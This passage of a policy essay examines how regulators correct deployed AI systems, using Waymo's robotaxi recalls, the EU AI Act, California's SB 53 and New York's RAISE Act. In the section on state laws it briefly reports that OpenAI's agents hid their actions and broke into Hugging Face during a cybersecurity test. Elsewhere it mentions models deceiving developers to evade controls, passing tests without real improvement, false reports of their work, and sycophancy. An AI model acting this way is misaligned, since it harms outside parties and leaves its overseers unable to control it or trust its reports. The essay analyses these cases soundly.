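| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes; failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | No final fix for closed lanes; the other finished two weeks earlier |

The November count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The number of recalled vehicles grew tenfold over the period, so the same flaw could appear in far more places at once in 2026 than in 2024.

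In most of these cases, Waymo had corrected the software before it reported the recall. The recall over gates is the clearest example. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and soon asked about seven collisions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) says that the company was already working on the problem, told NHTSA of nine more collisions, and finished updating its fleet in December 2024. It declared the recall in May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The recall changed nothing on the road, but it put the defect and the claimed remedy on public record, so NHTSA could later ask whether the remedy had worked.

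On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected deep water on a 40-mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The flood recall began with an interim measure that same day, when Waymo barred its cars from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This was apparently not enough, because in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

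### The stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Separately from this rule, Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to that release. The priority feature had caused no such trouble before, so the flaw lay in the combination of the old feature with the new predictions.

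On 22 September, Waymo recorded the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. Media reports prompted the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

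Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall, but she did not order it to do any of these. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district was still making the same request in late January 2026, when its count had reached 23 and the violations had continued after the recall.

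A pause at school times would have been a good interim measure. Pausing for a few hours a day would have removed most of the risk, and Waymo could have ended the pause as soon as it had evidence that the fix worked. It could have collected that evidence quickly. Waymo's safety chief said that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks come to about one per 1,200 encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,600 encounters without a violation, or about two weeks of driving, would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below that. Citations miss some violations, so the true rate was probably higher and the test could have been shorter. Waymo's filing says that the correction passed "successful validation" but gives no results.

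A later incident shows that a correct repair can leave the danger in place. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. On these preliminary findings, the software had detected that the car might need to wait, and the remote assistant made the mistake. Waymo had defined its recall by one cause in the code. A remedy requiring cars to stay stopped for school buses, whatever the cause of a failure, would have covered the remote assistants too.

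Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people commit this offence before it decided on the recall. The comparison matters if a ban would put worse drivers on the road, but it's a weak reason to leave a known flaw in place, because Waymo can correct its whole fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers.

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A query can lead NHTSA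 to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the first one failed.

NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which makes the word "majority" hard to interpret. The update was completed eight weeks after the first known case and more than 50 weeks before the query. If violations had continued at an unchanged rate, about 86 per cent of them would have come after the fix. If the share was instead 60 per cent, the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters. But if all of those later violations happened by mid-March, as Waymo's statement might suggest, the rate up to then fell by only about 30 per cent. The fix was incomplete in either case, but it may have helped a great deal or rather little.

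### California closes its freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that robotaxi companies need to operate there. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April that require a safety case and let the department limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before they can deploy ordinary cars. Driving that distance without a crash would support only the claim that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles, so most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

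In November the department used its power to restrict Waymo's freeway driving, after an earlier correction had failed to keep the company's cars out of construction zones. In April and May, Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones, and on 18 May seven of them drove between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Later, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and in early November another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. From 11 November the department barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in California until the company shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions".

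Waymo then stopped freeway service across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed the recall for closed lanes on 19 November, with the remedy still unfinished. In the school bus case, the cars had kept driving while NHTSA investigated whether the correction was good enough, whereas Waymo has to produce the evidence before its cars can return to California's freeways. Requiring evidence first gives a company a strong reason to test its correction properly, but it can also keep a safe system idle if the regulator is slow or asks for proof that nobody could supply.

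### Correction under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates comparable powers over many other kinds of AI. Its strictest product rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants or scoring credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system violates the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under Article 79, a national authority can order the provider to correct the system within at most 15 working days, and can restrict or ban it if the provider does too little.

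Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers a case closer to a design-basis flaw, in which a high-risk system meets every requirement of the Act and still presents a risk. The authority must then require measures to remove that risk, and the provider can't refuse on the grounds that it complied with the Act.

Providers do not yet have to meet the main high-risk duties, including those in Article 20. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

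Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal tied the cut-off to the postponed dates for the duties, so recruitment systems first sold during the additional 16 months would also qualify for the exemption.

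Suppose that in March 2027 a company sells a private employer a system for ranking job applicants, and in 2029 researchers find that it ranks people lower if they have taken parental leave. If the design has not changed significantly since December 2027, the high-risk rules do not apply and Article 20 does not oblige the company to correct the system. A competitor that launched a new system with the same flaw in January 2028 would have to act immediately. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply to both companies, so rejected applicants might win in court, but each would first have to discover what had happened. If the buyer were a public employment office, the exemption would end on 2 August 2030.

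The exemption also affects how the company might correct the flaw. Redesigning the ranking method could count as a significant change and bring the system under the whole Act. A small patch that adjusts some applicants' scores might avoid this but leave the cause in place. The Act explains "significant change" in terms of changes not foreseen in the original conformity assessment. An old system never had such an assessment, so a company could reasonably be unsure which repairs would end the exemption. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by stating that a change made only to correct a safety flaw does not end it.

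General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from their providers, test the models and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider comply with its duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a "systemic risk", meaning one from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole, if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A provider that ignores one of these requests can be fined. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties.

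These powers are four months old, but regulators have been applying older laws to AI for longer. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Within days, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. However, the order concerned privacy, and most kinds of dangerous model behavior don't break privacy rules.

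### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 places more emphasis on outside audits of developers.

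A reporting duty helps only if the law's definition covers the event and the developer notices it. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hid some of their actions and broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that qualifies. The law's reporting deadline would not have helped much, because OpenAI announced the attack within about a day of discovering its agents' part in it. By then, the agents had been reaching the internet since May.

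Neither the California law nor the New York one lets an official order a developer to retrain a model, withdraw it or return to an earlier version. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer violates its own published safety framework. These penalties give some legal force to a company's promise to pause under certain conditions. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. An auditor who finds a flaw also has little power unless the law or a contract requires the developer to act on the finding.

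Legislators had considered stronger powers. California's earlier bill SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was removed in negotiations with the governor.

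At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no agency can enforce it in court. It could still lead to corrections if an auditor's unfavorable report embarrassed a company or alarmed its directors. Voluntary recalls work in roughly the same way, except that the manufacturer knows the regulator could order one.

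The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This test could cover a chatbot that harms its users, but it fits less well when the people harmed don't use the product, or when the danger is a rare catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

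### The powers compared

| Rules | Who must report | Who may halt or restrict use | Test for a costly correction | Are old systems exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle law | The manufacturer | NHTSA can order a remedy; states can restrict permits | The risk is unreasonable | No, but the right to a free remedy generally ends after 15 years |
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider, once the duties apply | National authorities | The measure is appropriate to the breach or risk | Yes, until a significant design change; public-sector systems until August 2030 |
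| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | The Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Only until August 2027 |
| California and New York | Developers of the largest models | Nobody, under these laws | None, because no official can order one | No general exemption |
| White House accord | Nobody by law | The company itself | The company's own judgement | Left to the company |

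None of these rules requires a calculation like the one the NRC makes for a reactor retrofit. Without one, an authority can act quickly on an obvious danger, such as a robotaxi driving among road workers, but it has little guidance when a correction is expensive and the harm is uncertain, as with the filtered vents. In those cases, the meaning of "appropriate" could depend on what the authority and the company's lawyers agree to.

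### Whether the law should require retrofits

The strongest reason for a duty to correct AI systems already in use is that correction often costs little compared with the harm. Engineers would have had to rebuild part of each reactor to fit a filtered vent, whereas Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days. The usual argument for exempting old systems, that changing them costs too much, is therefore weak for software its developer controls. The people at risk may also have no way to protect themselves. A child getting off a school bus in Austin had not chosen to ride in a Waymo, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to test its agents.

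However, correcting an AI system takes more than installing an update. The new version needs testing and may behave worse in other ways, as has happened after attempts to train out one failure. Businesses that built products on the old version may have to test them again. A company that faces an expensive order after every reported flaw might also look less hard for flaws, as reactor operators once had reason to do under the NRC's grades.

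Developers can also argue that they replace models faster than any regulator can investigate. NHTSA opened its query 354 days after Waymo finished the school-bus update, and an AI company may release several models in that time. But the next model may inherit the flaw, so fast replacement is a weak argument against a duty to correct it, though a good one against orders that name a particular version. An order could instead require the company to show that the failure is gone from whatever version it currently offers, and would then still apply after each replacement.

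Regulators' lack of expertise is a more serious difficulty. NHTSA learned from Waymo how many cars had the fault, what had caused it and what the new software did. An agency that depends on the developer for such facts can't safely design a correction for a frontier model, and ordering a particular kind of training could easily make the model worse. Vehicle law partly avoids this problem, because NHTSA can judge a defect by its record of failures and leave the remedy to the manufacturer. A regulator of general-purpose AI could do the same if it had access to incident records and could run its own tests before and after the correction. It would still need people who could tell whether a model had really improved or had only learned to pass the tests.

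A law that lets a regulator order corrections to AI systems would also need to define failure. Traffic law made it clear that a Waymo should not pass a stopped school bus, but no comparable rule limits how much a chatbot may flatter its users. A regulator with power to correct "harmful" answers could end up policing opinions. A narrow duty would be easier to defend, covering failures such as unauthorised access to other people's computers, practical help with weapons that could kill many people, and false reports to users about what the system has done. Developers can test for these failures, and few would argue that customers buy the product for them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably fall outside such a duty, even though it reached hundreds of millions of people.
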